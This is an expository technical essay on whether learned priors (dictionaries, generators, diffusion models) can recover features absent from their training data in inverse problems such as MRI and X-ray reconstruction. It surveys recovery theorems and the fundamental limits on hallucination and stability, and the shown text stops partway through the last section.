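# Whether learned priors can recover features absent from their training data

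## What a learned prior is and what it means for a feature to be absent

A learned prior is a model, fitted to examples, of which signals are plausible. Researchers use it to fill in what measurements don't determine. An MRI scanner, for instance, records frequency components of an image, often fewer than the image has pixels, and software must reconstruct the image from them. A prior fitted to many earlier images usually makes the reconstruction sharper and less noisy than the measurements alone would allow.

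The difficulty arises when the new case contains something the earlier examples did not, such as a tumour of an unfamiliar shape. The reconstruction may still show the tumour, or it may show ordinary tissue in its place and look just as convincing. Astronomers who image a black hole face the same problem, as do biologists who predict the shape of an unfamiliar protein and engineers who train a model on human judgements and then rely on it in situations nobody judged. In all these cases, a feature can go missing because the measurements carry no information about it, because the prior cannot represent it, or because the prior gives it so little weight that the measurements cannot compensate.

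### What measurements leave open

To infer an unknown signal x from measurements y is to solve an inverse problem:

y = A(x) + noise

Here A, the forward operator, is the known map from the signal to the measurements. For a scanner, it is the physics that determines what readings a given body produces. In the simplest case A is linear, a table of numbers with one row per measurement and one column per unknown. A problem with fewer measurements than unknowns is underdetermined. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) point out in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* that recovery is then impossible, even without noise, unless one assumes something about the signal's structure.

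The reason is the null space, the set of changes to a signal that leave its (linear, noiseless) measurements unchanged. If v is such a change, then A(x + v) = A(x), so x and x + v cannot be distinguished from the measurements y alone. In one experiment, Bora and colleagues reconstructed colour photographs of faces, each made of 12,288 numbers, from 500 measurements. That leaves at least 11,788 independent directions in which the picture could change without affecting the measurements.

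A prior supplies a way to choose among the candidates, and Bayes' rule combines it with the measurements:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The likelihood p(y | x) is the probability of the measurements if x were the true signal. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ it is proportional to exp(−‖A(x) − y‖² / 2σ²), so it falls as the misfit grows. The prior p(x) is the plausibility of x before anyone measured anything. Their product, rescaled so that it sums to one, is the posterior, a distribution over signals. Now take two candidates x and x + v that differ only by something in the null space. Their likelihoods are equal and cancel, which leaves

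p(x + v | y) / p(x | y) = p(x + v) / p(x).

The measurements have no influence on this comparison. Any preference between the two signals was in the prior already.

### Dictionaries, generators and diffusion models

For a long time, researchers designed priors by hand. The common total variation prior, for example, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours images made of flat patches. Researchers instead fit a learned prior to examples. Its simplest form is a dictionary, a set of learned building blocks (atoms) whose weighted sums represent signals. The learning algorithm looks for atoms that can represent each training example using only a few at a time.

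A generator is a neural network G that turns a short list of numbers z into a full signal G(z). Bora and colleagues used one with 20 inputs for handwritten digits of 784 pixels, and one with 100 inputs for the faces. To reconstruct an image, they searched for the z that makes ‖AG(z) − y‖² small, with a mild penalty on large z, and returned G(z). The result always lies in the range of the generator, which is the set of signals G can output. This range includes only a small part of the possible images, since 20 inputs cannot produce every arrangement of 784 pixels. The representation error is the distance from the true signal to the nearest signal in the range.

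Most recent work uses diffusion models, which Wang and Bouman (2026), in *When the Prior Is Wrong*, describe as the state of the art among learned priors for imaging. Training starts from a clean example x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

ᾱₜ shrinks towards zero as the step t rises, so late steps are nearly pure noise. A network learns to predict ε from xₜ. To generate an image, one starts from noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. The best guess at the clean image behind a noisy one depends on which clean images are common, so a good denoiser carries the prior implicitly, even though it never computes p(x) directly.

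Adding the measurements y to the loop turns this into a reconstruction method. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer, 2026) compares several ways to do this. In each cycle, one of these methods, DiffPIR, denoises the current estimate, moves it towards agreement with y, and then adds fresh noise.

A diffusion model that works directly on pixels starts from a noise image as large as the picture, so its output isn't limited to what a short list of inputs can produce. *Efficient Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Noisy Inverse Problems* (2025) attributes the weaker results of older generators to their representation errors. A diffusion prior is limited more by the probabilities it assigns. An unfamiliar image may be possible but so improbable that the solver practically never returns it.

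### A three-pixel example

A three-pixel signal, (x1, x2, x3), shows how a feature gets lost. The instrument records two numbers, x1 + x2 and x3. The first two pixels were equal in every training example, so the dictionary holds two atoms, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The true signal is (2, 0, 1), with the first pixel bright and the second dark.

The measurements are therefore 2 and 1. A sum of the atoms with weights a and b would produce the measurements 2a and b, so a = 1 and b = 1, and the reconstruction is (1, 1, 1). This reconstruction fits the measurements perfectly, but the truth differs from it by (1, −1, 0). That difference lies in the null space because moving brightness between the first two pixels does not change their sum. The error therefore cannot be detected by checking data consistency, meaning how closely a reconstruction reproduces the measurements when passed through the forward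 operator.

A richer dictionary does not help by itself. If we add the atom (1, −1, 0) with weight c, every signal of the form (1 + c, 1 − c, 1) fits exactly. These signals include the true one, at c = 1, but also (1, 1, 1) and the mirror image (0, 2, 1). The usual tie-breaker, a preference for small weights, brings the answer back to c = 0.

If x1 is also measured alone and the result is 2, the original dictionary has to bring both 2a and a close to 2. The best fit minimises (2a − 2)² + (a − 2)², which gives a = 1.2 and a squared residual of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. If the instrument's noise is small compared with that, the analyst knows that something in the model is wrong. With the extra atom, the fit is exact at a = 1 and c = 1 and recovers the true signal.

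The extra measurement makes the original dictionary's answer slightly worse. The new answer, (1.2, 1.2, 1), has a squared error of 2.08, compared with 2 for the old one. The dictionary could not improve on the old answer, which was already the closest signal to the truth it can express, with a representation error of √2. But the extra measurement makes the failure visible and gives a more flexible prior information it can use.

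A prior can also give the atom (1, −1, 0) a small weight instead of excluding it or admitting it freely. Suppose c has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the first two readings are exact, and the reading of x1 is again 2, from an instrument whose noise has standard deviation σ. The true value of c is 1, and its posterior mean is s² / (s² + σ²). For s = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.5, so half of the feature is lost. A reading ten times as precise raises the estimate to 0.99. If σ stays at 0.1 and s shrinks to 0.01, the estimate drops to about 0.01, so the reconstruction nearly omits the feature even though the prior can express it and the data contain it. Without the reading of x1, the estimate is 0 for every s.

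Bora and colleagues similarly sort reconstruction errors into representation error, measurement error (the measurements do not hold all the information) and optimisation error (the search misses the best available answer). Optimisation error complicates the diagnosis for diffusion models. *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (2026) cites proofs that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, sampling from the posterior can be intractable even when the problem is linear and the diffusion model itself is easy to sample from. Practical solvers therefore approximate the posterior, and may miss a feature that the prior and the data together support.

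### Ways for a feature to be absent

"Absent from the training data" can mean several things. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) distinguish them using the support of a distribution, roughly the set of cases to which it gives nonzero probability.

A feature may have parts that never appear in the training data. Formally, the test distribution gives positive probability to a region where the training distribution gives none. For example, a robot may learn to reach goals in one block of space and then have to reach goals in another. An ordinary network's predictions in the new region can be arbitrarily bad unless its designers build in further knowledge.

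In other cases, the parts are familiar and only their combination is new. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) gives the example of predicting the effect of two drugs together from the response to each alone. With the right structure, this is easier than handling a part that is itself new. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to draw two simple shapes on a black canvas from a description of each shape's position, form, size and colour. In training, one shape always stayed in a fixed base state while the other varied, so the networks saw every state of each shape but few of the pairings. A standard network explained 95 per cent of the variance on pairings of the kind it had trained on. Over all pairings, it scored −0.50 on the same measure, worse than always guessing the average image. A network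 with the compositional structure built in, one part for each shape and a known rule for overlaying them, still explained 95 per cent over all pairings. Both networks trained on compositional data, so familiar parts alone are not enough for a model to generalise to new combinations.

Finally, a feature may occur in the population that the training examples were drawn from but be missing from them by chance. If it occurs in a fraction p of cases, a training set of N independent cases omits it with probability (1 − p)^N. If one patient in 10,000 has a condition, a set of 10,000 scans contains no example of it about 37 per cent of the time. Nobody can then tell from the scans alone whether the condition is rare or impossible. Wang and Bouman list missing coverage of rare phenomena among the faults that scientific priors inherit from simulations and small training sets.

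Whether a signal contains a new part or only a new combination of old parts depends on how one describes it. Suppose the three-pixel dictionary came from the examples (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 1). Described pixel by pixel, the true signal (2, 0, 1) is a new combination, because each pixel has taken its value before. Described in atoms, it requires a part that is not in the dictionary. Netanyahu and colleagues turn some problems of new parts into problems of new combinations by describing an unfamiliar case as a familiar case plus a familiar difference. Their guarantee also requires further conditions on the function to be learned.

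None of these kinds of absence determines whether a prior can return the feature. The same small dictionary can express (5, 5, 3), even though none of its examples has a similar brightness, because the first two pixels are equal, as they are in every example. It cannot express (2, 0, 1) at any brightness, because the first two pixels differ. Almost every new photograph is outside the training set, but that is a much weaker condition than being outside what the prior can express.

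Experiments by Bora and colleagues show both conditions on real images, all held out of training. With 25 measurements of a handwritten digit, their generator did as well as Lasso did with 400. Lasso is a standard method that assumes most pixels are zero. The generator could therefore come close to digits that were not in its training data. Its results stopped improving after about 100 measurements, though, and Lasso overtook it beyond 500. Even when the researchers gave the generator the complete image, the average error per pixel was 0.005, compared with 0.009 from 100 measurements. For faces, the corresponding figures were 0.020 and 0.028. Recovery was almost perfect from very few measurements when the images came from the generator, so most of the remaining error on real images was representation error. The held-out digits were ordinary digits from the same collection as the training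 digits, so they tested only a very mild form of novelty.

### How much the measurements settle

How much a prior's gaps matter depends on how much the reconstruction relies on the prior. Denker and colleagues classify linear inverse problems by how far apart two signals can be when both are plausible and consistent with the data to within some tolerance. They treat the result as a spectrum with three regions.

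- **Ill-conditioned.** The null space is empty apart from zero, so noiseless measurements would determine the signal, but inverting A amplifies the noise. An everyday example is a photograph blurred in a known way. Less noise means less need for a prior.
- **Identifiable with a prior.** Many signals fit the data, but only one of them (up to small variations) is plausible. A photograph with 60 per cent of its pixels missing at random is of this kind, since the surviving pixels still show what the picture contains.
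- **Non-identifiable.** Several clearly different signals are plausible and fit the data. If a box covers a dog's left eye in the photograph, the eye's colour is gone. Removing all the noise would not bring it back, and any method that returns a finished picture has to invent one.

Imaging the same object can fall in different regions of this spectrum, depending on the number of viewing angles. Denker and colleagues reconstructed images of walnuts from X-ray scans, a task that lies in the first two regions with 128 angles but is non-identifiable with 8 or 16. With so few angles, the diffusion methods hallucinated realistic structure that the walnut did not contain, and some of the resulting images matched the measurements to within the noise.

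The classification takes the set of plausible signals as given, and an absent feature is a gap in that set. With its original dictionary, the three-pixel problem with two measurements is identifiable, because exactly one combination of the atoms fits. If (1, −1, 0) is also plausible, the same measurements leave the problem non-identifiable. Measuring x1 as well determines the signal without any prior. A narrow prior can therefore make a problem look identifiable when it is not, and the measurements will not always reveal the error. Wang and Bouman observe that the data can show that a change to the prior improves the fit, but not whether the accompanying changes in the null space are physically meaningful. Those changes have to be justified on other grounds.

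## What recovery theorems guarantee

One way to justify a reconstruction is with a recovery theorem, which gives conditions on the measurements and the true signal under which the reconstruction must be close to that signal. The conditions on the signal matter most for features absent from the training data, because a signal with such a feature may violate them. These conditions vary considerably with how much of the prior is learned from examples.

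### Sparse signals in a known dictionary

The oldest guarantees involve no learning. In 2006, Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, and separately David Donoho, published the founding results of compressed sensing, the recovery of signals from fewer measurements than unknowns. These results assume that the dictionary of n atoms is given and that the true signal is s-sparse, meaning that it is a weighted sum of at most s of those atoms. Recovery doesn't require knowing in advance which atoms the signal uses or what their weights are.

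In the simplest case the atoms are the n coordinates themselves, so an s-sparse signal has at most s nonzero entries. The measurement matrix A then has to satisfy the restricted isometry property. For some δ below 1, and for every pair of s-sparse signals u and v,

(1 − δ)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖A(u − v)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖u − v‖²

This means A roughly preserves the distance between any two sparse signals. If sparse signals u and v both fit the same noiseless measurements, then A(u − v) is zero, and the left-hand inequality implies u = v. The null space of A is still very large, but it contains no difference between two distinct sparse signals. The three-pixel problem with its two original measurements fails this condition once the dictionary includes (1, −1, 0), because that atom is in the null space.

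The property guarantees that only one sparse answer exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it. Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard, as Bora and colleagues note, so no efficient general method is known. The founders of the field instead minimised the sum of the absolute values of the weights. That problem is convex, so it is easy to solve, and it has the same solution when δ is small enough.

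Random Gaussian measurements typically have the restricted isometry property once their number reaches the order of s log(n/s), as Leong and Traonmilin (2025) recall in *A Recovery Theory for Diffusion Priors*. For n = 10,000 and s = 50, this is 50 × ln 200, or about 265, up to a constant factor. The logarithm appears because each additional measurement multiplies the number of signals one can distinguish. There are about 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 atoms out of 10,000, and the natural logarithm of that number is 312, so a few hundred measurements can distinguish them all.

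A million training images could include at most a million of those 10¹³⁵ combinations. The theorem holds for all of them at once, so recovering a new combination of known atoms requires no more measurements than recovering a familiar one.

New parts are also less of a problem here than one might expect. Researchers often use a complete basis, such as wavelets, in which every signal has some representation. An unfamiliar part then needs more atoms, but it isn't impossible. If a lesion adds 30 atoms to a signal that would otherwise use 50, s log(n/s) rises from 265 to about 386. With too few measurements for that, the failure is gradual. Candès, Romberg and Tao proved an error bound of the form

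C₁ · noise + C₂ · ‖x − x_s‖₁ / √s

where x_s keeps only the s largest weights of x and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the weights that remain. The prior's cost is proportional to what the sparse approximation leaves out, and more measurements allow a larger s and so a smaller remainder.

### Learning the dictionary from examples

A dictionary fitted to a particular kind of signal can describe it with fewer atoms than a general-purpose basis, but then the guarantee also depends on whether the learner found the right atoms. Each training example is a combination of atoms, so Y = DW, where the columns of Y are the examples, the columns of D are the atoms, and W holds the weights. The learner is given only Y, so it cannot determine the order of the atoms. It also cannot determine their scale, since doubling an atom and halving its weights leaves Y unchanged.

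Apart from that ambiguity, examples can determine the atoms if each example uses few of them and each atom appears often enough and in varied enough combinations with others. For an invertible n-by-n dictionary with random sparse weights, Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright proved in 2012 that on the order of n log n examples are enough.

The three-pixel dictionary shows why it matters that training data combine parts in different ways. The first two pixels always occurred together with equal weights, so the learner merged two parts into the single atom (1, 1, 0). As a result, the dictionary could not represent the new combination (2, 0, 1).

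How often each atom occurs sets a lower limit on the number of examples needed. If 10,000 atoms are equally common and each example uses 50 of them at random, then 1,000 examples leave about 67 atoms unused on average, while 2,000 leave fewer than one. Real atoms are rarely equally common. If an atom occurs in only one of every 10,000 examples, it takes tens of thousands of examples for it to appear more than a few times.

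An atom that no example used cannot be learned from the examples alone. Let D and D′ be two dictionaries that differ only in the kth atom. If no example uses that atom, its row of weights in W is zero, so DW = D′W and the two dictionaries produce identical training data. Any learning procedure must therefore give the same result for both, and that result can be right for at most one of them. Learning the atom requires knowledge from another source. For example, a designer who knows that patterns can occur anywhere in an image can make the learner reuse each atom at every position, including positions where no example showed it.

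### A generator and the distance to its range

A generator learns the whole set of plausible signals, and the main theorem of Bora and colleagues bounds the price of whatever that set leaves out. Let G be a network with k inputs and d layers of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Let A be a random Gaussian matrix with at least on the order of k·d·log n rows. Then for any true signal x*, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of measurements grows,

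‖G(ẑ) − x*‖ ≤ 6 · min_z ‖G(z) − x*‖ + 3‖η‖ + 2ε

Here η is the noise, and the optimisation error ε is the amount by which the answer's misfit exceeds the smallest misfit any z could achieve. The error is at most 6 times the representation error, plus 3 times the noise, plus 2 times the optimisation error. The theorem puts no condition on x*, so it also covers signals with unfamiliar features. Their distance from the range enters the bound as the representation error.

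The number of measurements again comes from counting. The range of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces of at most k dimensions, and the logarithm of the number of pieces is on the order of k·d·log n. For other networks, a similar theorem needs on the order of k log L measurements, where L limits how fast the output can change with the input. Neither count predicts how many measurements are needed in practice. For the three-layer handwritten-digit generator, the first gives 20 × 3 × ln 784, or about 400 before the unknown constant, but the generator's results stopped improving after about 100 measurements.

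The proof needs a substitute for the restricted isometry property. The difference between two sparse signals is itself sparse, with at most 2s nonzero entries, whereas the difference between two faces is not a face. Bora and colleagues therefore state a condition on the differences directly. A matrix A satisfies their set-restricted eigenvalue condition on a set S if, for all x₁ and x₂ in S,

‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖ ≥ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖ − δ

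Signals in S that differ a lot must produce measurements that differ a lot. The slack δ relaxes this requirement for signals that are very close together, and it is zero for ReLU networks.

Now let x̄ be the point in the range closest to the truth, at distance r, and let x̂ be the reconstruction. With high probability, the random matrix at most doubles the length of x̄ − x*, so x̄ misses the measurements by at most 2r + ‖η‖. The search returns a point that fits at most ε worse than the best one, so x̂ misses by at most 2r + ‖η‖ + ε. Adding the two gives ‖A(x̂ − x̄)‖ ≤ 4r + 2‖η‖ + ε. Both points lie in the range, so by the condition they are no further apart than this quantity divided by γ. Finally, x̄ itself is r away from the truth, hence

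‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ (4/γ + 1) · r + (2‖η‖ + ε)/γ

For γ = 0.8 the three coefficients are 6, 2.5 and 1.25, which is within the 6, 3 and 2 of the theorem.

Since the answer lies in the range, r is also a floor under the error, and no number of measurements will reduce it. The representation errors that Bora and colleagues measured, 0.005 per pixel for digits and 0.020 for faces, are squared errors. Over the 784 pixels of a digit, 0.005 per pixel corresponds to a distance of about 2.0, while the noise had a typical length of 0.1. The theorem therefore limits the error to about 6 × 2.0 + 3 × 0.1, or roughly 12, almost all of it due to the representation error. The actual error with 100 measurements corresponds to a distance of about 2.7. For faces the floor is about 15.7 and the actual error with 500 measurements about 18.5. (The floors are estimates, because Bora and colleagues assumed that their search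 found the nearest point in the range.)

In both cases the error was much closer to the lower bound than to the upper bound. The upper bound of 12 is useless as a number, since an entirely black image has an error of only 10 for a digit with 100 white pixels. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error behaves, in particular that it grows at most in proportion to r as the signal moves away from the range.

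In *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018) proved that training can make the representation error r small on average, under ideal conditions. The generator is trained against a second network that tries to tell the generator's outputs from real data. If both networks have enough capacity and the second is optimal at every step, the expected error tends to zero. This expectation is taken over the distribution that the training data come from, so a kind of image that the distribution never produces contributes nothing to it and may be at any distance from the generator's range. A rare kind contributes very little. For example, one image in 10,000 with an error of 10 adds 0.001 to the average. Kabkab and colleagues add that the conditions may be too strict in practice.

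More inputs can bring the range closer to unfamiliar signals, but they also allow more wrong answers. *Tunable Latent Generative Priors for Compressed Sensing and Inverse Problems* (Gunn, Cocola and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a choice between high representation error and overfitting to noise. The guarantee also depends on how the signal is measured. Bora and colleagues sharpened low-resolution digits and faces, where each measurement is the average of a small block of pixels, but they warn that such measurements may not satisfy the set-restricted eigenvalue condition, in which case their theorems do not apply.

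### Positive probability near the truth

Like diffusion models, some other generative models are limited more by the probabilities they assign to images than by the range of images they can produce. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling*, point out that generators such as Glow can also output every possible image. Knowing that the true image is in the range therefore provides no information, and recovering it without using the probabilities would require as many measurements as there are pixels.

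Lorraine Schwartz proved the classic theorem about priors of this kind in 1965. As independent observations accumulate from a distribution that depends on the unknown truth, the posterior concentrates around the truth under two conditions. The prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, and statistical tests based on the observations must be able to tell the truth from the alternatives outside a neighbourhood. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which one observation raises the log-likelihood of the truth relative to an alternative.

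These conditions rule out the two ways of losing a feature. The first condition fails if the prior gives no probability to the region around the truth. The second fails if the feature lies in the null space, because no test can detect it there, no matter how many times an instrument repeats the same measurements.

In the three-pixel example, the weight c has a true value of 1 and a Gaussian prior with standard deviation s. After N independent readings of x1, the posterior mean of c is N s² / (N s² + σ²). For s = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, this mean is about 0.01 after one reading, 0.5 after 100, and 0.99 after 10,000. For s = 0, it stays at 0 regardless of N. When some other quantity is uncertain, the posterior still narrows as data accumulate, so a prior that excludes the truth can produce a posterior tightly concentrated on the best-fitting wrong answer.

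The number of readings needed to recover an unfamiliar feature depends on the logarithm of its prior probability. If the prior gives the feature probability w, and each reading adds D to its log-likelihood on average, about ln(1/w) / D readings bring the odds to even. When the feature shifts each reading by one standard deviation of the noise, D is 0.5, so a feature with a prior probability of one in a million takes about 28 readings, and one in a trillion takes about 55. The narrow Gaussian above gave the feature far less weight. Its density is smaller at c = 1 than at c = 0 by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰⁰, and each reading contributes 50, so recovery took a hundred readings.

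Positive probability is therefore a weak requirement, and many learned priors formally meet it. For example, a diffusion model that stops with a little noise left in its output gives every image some density. Schwartz's theorem applies whether that density is one in a million or e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, but a single scan provides a fixed amount of data, which may be too little to overcome a very low density.

### When the learned distribution is only approximately right

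Jalal and colleagues prove a guarantee for a fixed number of measurements. They distinguish the distribution R of the true signals from the learned distribution P. Their method, posterior sampling, draws one signal at random from the posterior given by P and the measurements.

The number of measurements needed depends on how spread out R is. Jalal and colleagues measure this spread with an approximate covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius η that contain, say, 99 per cent of the probability. In one of their examples, R is a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviations along successive directions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Every signal is possible under this distribution, but the logarithm of its covering number is only of the order 1/η², however many directions there are. For η = 0.1, that means on the order of 100 measurements. In the sparse case, the logarithm is of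 the order s log(n/s), which matches the classical count.

The main theorem guarantees that ‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ Cη with 97 per cent probability when the number of measurements is on the order of this logarithm. Here C is an unspecified constant and η is at least the noise level σ. A matching lower bound shows that no method can achieve this with far fewer measurements. The proof starts with two small balls that are far apart, each holding half of the probability. Posterior sampling returns a signal from the wrong ball only to the extent that the two balls produce overlapping measurements, and this overlap shrinks exponentially with the number of random measurements. Covering R with many balls extends the argument to other distributions.

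P need not equal R, but the theorem requires the Wasserstein distance between them to be at most σ. This is the average distance that probability would have to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. P can therefore omit some signals completely. Suppose σ is 1 and one patient in 100 has an abnormality that puts the true image at a distance of 100 from everything in P. If P is correct for all other patients, the Wasserstein distance is about 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the theorem applies. But posterior sampling can only return images that P contains, so every patient with the abnormality gets a reconstruction at least 100 away from the truth. These failures fit within the 3 per cent that the theorem permits.

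The 97 per cent probability is an average over signals as well as over matrices and noise, so it implies little about any particular rare signal. A stricter version of the theorem implies more, but it needs a much stronger assumption, that R can be matched to P without moving any probability mass further than σ. The error is then of the order σ + η for all but an exponentially small fraction of cases. Under this assumption, the prior may omit the exact truth, but it must contain something within the noise level of it, with a matching probability. The distribution in the example fails this requirement by a factor of 100.

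The noise level sets the limit because two signals closer together than the noise produce almost the same measurements, so the posterior is much the same for a true signal from R as for its neighbour in P. In *Recovery Guarantees for Posterior Sampling of One-Bit Compressed Sensing*, Ma, Wu and Liu (2026) derive the same condition for instruments that record only whether each measurement is positive or negative. They explain that if the mismatch is too large, the measurements of true signals and of learned ones may hardly overlap, even after noise blurs them. The posterior can then place little probability near the truth, and the guarantee fails. One-bit instruments also need more data. To reach an accuracy of η, the required number of measurements grows as 1/η² when the noise is small and as σ²/η⁴ when it is large.

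Sampling also matters, because the common alternative of returning the single most probable signal can fail. Jalal and colleagues describe a distribution that produces an all-zero image 1 per cent of the time and otherwise draws from a continuous range of images. The all-zero image is the only individual image with positive probability, so the alternative method always returns it and is wrong 99 per cent of the time. In an experiment with faces whose hair and background were missing, that method returned the same washed-out picture on every run, while posterior sampling returned a variety of plausible completions. Such variety shows the user that the measurements did not settle the answer, but it covers only possibilities that are likely under the prior.

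### Guarantees for diffusion priors

The theorem on posterior sampling assumes that one can draw from the posterior, which may be computationally intractable. Several recent results cover concrete algorithms for diffusion models. They rely on the score (the gradient of the log density), which a denoiser supplies at each noise level.

Some of these results concern only the quality of the sampling. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) bounds the distance between an algorithm's output and the posterior in terms of the accuracy of the learned score. If the posterior gives a feature almost no probability, an accurate sampler will almost never produce it. *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025) shows that if any method, however slow, can come within r of the truth, an efficient algorithm can come within 2r, given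 a rough first estimate, accurate scores, and a prior density whose logarithm is concave around typical signals. This guarantee is again an average over signals from the prior, so it doesn't cover a signal that the prior almost never produces.

Leong and Traonmilin prove convergence to the true signal itself. They assume that the signals lie exactly in a low-dimensional set Σ and that there is no noise in the measurements. As the noise level of a diffusion model falls, its denoiser behaves more and more like a projection P, which moves any point to the nearest point in Σ. Their algorithm alternates this projection with a correction towards the measurements:

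xₙ₊₁ = P(xₙ) − μ Aᵀ(A P(xₙ) − y)

Convergence requires δβ < 1, where δ comes from a restricted isometry condition on Σ and β is the largest factor by which the projection can increase the distance to a point in Σ. For sparse signals, β is at most about 1.62, so δ must be below about 0.62.

One of their examples is a mixture of Gaussian distributions on several subspaces. In an experiment with 64 unknowns, 20 measurements and eight subspaces of dimension 5, the estimates first drifted towards the border between subspaces, then moved away, settled on the correct subspace and converged quickly. If the true signal had come from a ninth subspace, the projection would still have mapped to one of the eight. Sparse signals are a special case of this mixture, with one subspace for every possible choice of s coordinates, so the theorem covers any sparse combination. But that prior is an exact formula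 that gives every combination the same weight. A network trained on examples would have to infer the combinations missing from its training data. Leong and Traonmilin leave measurement noise and mismatch between the learned prior and the true distribution to future work.

*Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* goes further on both points. Its prior sets each of the n coordinates to zero with probability 1 − s/n and otherwise draws it from a standard Gaussian. The true signal may be any fixed signal with k nonzero entries. It need not look like a typical draw from the prior, and k may differ from s. If the nonzero entries stand out clearly from the noise, and the signal is not so large that the Gaussian part of the prior shrinks it too much, the error is of order σ√k, apart from logarithmic terms. This is close to the best that any method can achieve. The result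 also extends to signals that are sparse in an unknown orthonormal basis, which the algorithm does not need as an input because the score already contains it.

The theorem describes how the numbers of measurements and steps grow with the number of unknowns, n, and its figures are far from practical. The number of measurements includes a factor log⁴(en/(εσ)), where ε is the permitted probability of failure. For n = 10,000, that factor alone exceeds 10,000, which is more than one measurement per unknown. The number of steps grows as n⁶, which is 10²⁴ for the same n.

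For features absent from the training data, the most important assumption is that the learned score is accurate at the points the algorithm is likely to visit, which lie closer and closer to the true signal as the noise level falls. The probability of success is at least 1 − ε minus a constant times the score error at those points. Training usually controls the score error on average over noisy versions of the training examples. If the true signal contains something those examples lacked, the network has to be accurate in a region where it had little or no data. The theorem assumes this accuracy, and a low training error does not establish it.

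## What no reconstruction method can recover

Recovery theorems all require measurements that distinguish the possible signals. When two signals give the same measurements, no reconstruction method can be accurate on both, whatever its design or training.

### Two signals with the same measurements

Let Ψ be any reconstruction method, so that Ψ(y) is the signal it returns for the measurements y. Suppose that x and x′ are different signals with A(x) = A(x′) = y. The method gets the same input in both cases, so it returns the same output. By the triangle inequality,

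‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − Ψ(y)‖ + ‖Ψ(y) − x′‖

The terms on the right are the method's errors on the two signals. Their sum is at least the distance between the signals, so one error is at least half that distance. Randomizing the method doesn't help, because the inequality holds for every draw and therefore for the average errors.

Noise increases the number of signal pairs that can produce the same reading. If the noise can have any size below ε, two signals x and x′ can do so whenever ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖ < 2ε. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that every method's worst error is at least half the largest distance between two plausible signals that can share a reading, and that no higher bound holds in general.

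In the three-pixel problem with its two original readings, x1 + x2 and x3, the signals (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) both give 2 and 1. The signals are 2.83 apart, so every method has an error of at least 1.41 on one of them. The answer (1, 1, 1) is halfway between them and has an error of 1.41 on each. A method that returns (2, 0, 1) has no error on the first signal and an error of 2.83 on the second.

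Training can push a method towards this second, lopsided behaviour. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) prove that for some sets of signals, no method that is accurate on the training examples has the smallest possible worst-case error. Their proof uses two colliding signals, only one of which is in the training set. If the training set contains (2, 0, 1) but not (0, 2, 1), a method that reproduces the first signal makes twice the unavoidable error on the second.

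If a feature lies wholly in the null space, the measurements are the same whether or not the object has it, so a method that shows the feature when it is present also shows it when it is absent. Only the prior can supply the feature, and a correct result is a correct guess, though it may be a good one. If 90 of every 100 patients with certain measurements have the feature, a method that always draws it is right for 90 of them and invents it for 10. But making that guess well requires knowing the frequency, which training data without the feature do not contain.

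The argument doesn't require A to be linear or the signal to be an image, so it also applies to inferring values from human judgements when two sets of values would lead to the same judgements.

### Details that the measurements barely register

Many details are not strictly invisible but leave only a faint trace in the measurements. Take a detail d with ‖d‖ = 1 and ‖Ad‖ = 0.01, and compare a signal x with x′ = x + d. Suppose the method amplifies changes in the measurements by a factor of at most L:

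‖Ψ(y) − Ψ(y′)‖ ≤ L‖y − y′‖

A small L means that the method is stable. Going from x to its reconstruction, from there to the reconstruction of x′, and then to x′ itself gives

‖d‖ ≤ (error on x) + L‖Ad‖ + (error on x′)

The two errors therefore add up to at least 1 − 0.01L. This lower bound is 0.99 for L = 1 and 0.9 for L = 10. The method can recover both signals exactly only if L is at least 100.

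This is the accuracy-stability trade-off. In the version that Gottschling and colleagues prove, the method recovers both signals to within η, and ‖Ad‖ is at most η. Then, near the measurements of x,

L ≥ (‖d‖ − 2η) / η

For η = 0.01, L is at least 98. With this much amplification, a disturbance of 0.01 in the measurements can change the image by about as much as the detail itself. If the noise equals Ad, the method adds the detail to the image of an object that lacks it, and if the noise equals −Ad, it removes the detail from the image of an object that has it.

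How much this matters depends on the typical size of the noise. Suppose three instruments have noise with standard deviations of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in the direction of Ad. If the weight of d has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, the posterior mean amplifies their readings in that direction by factors of about 99, 50 and 1. The first instrument's factor would be too large for the other two.

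### How a stable method inserts a missing detail

Keeping L small avoids the instability, but the method may then show the detail where it does not exist. The hallucination theorem of Gottschling and colleagues assumes that ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ and that the method recovers x + d to within δ. Then, for any noise e with ‖e‖ ≤ δ, the reconstruction of the detail-free signal x satisfies

‖Ψ(Ax + e) − (x + d)‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ

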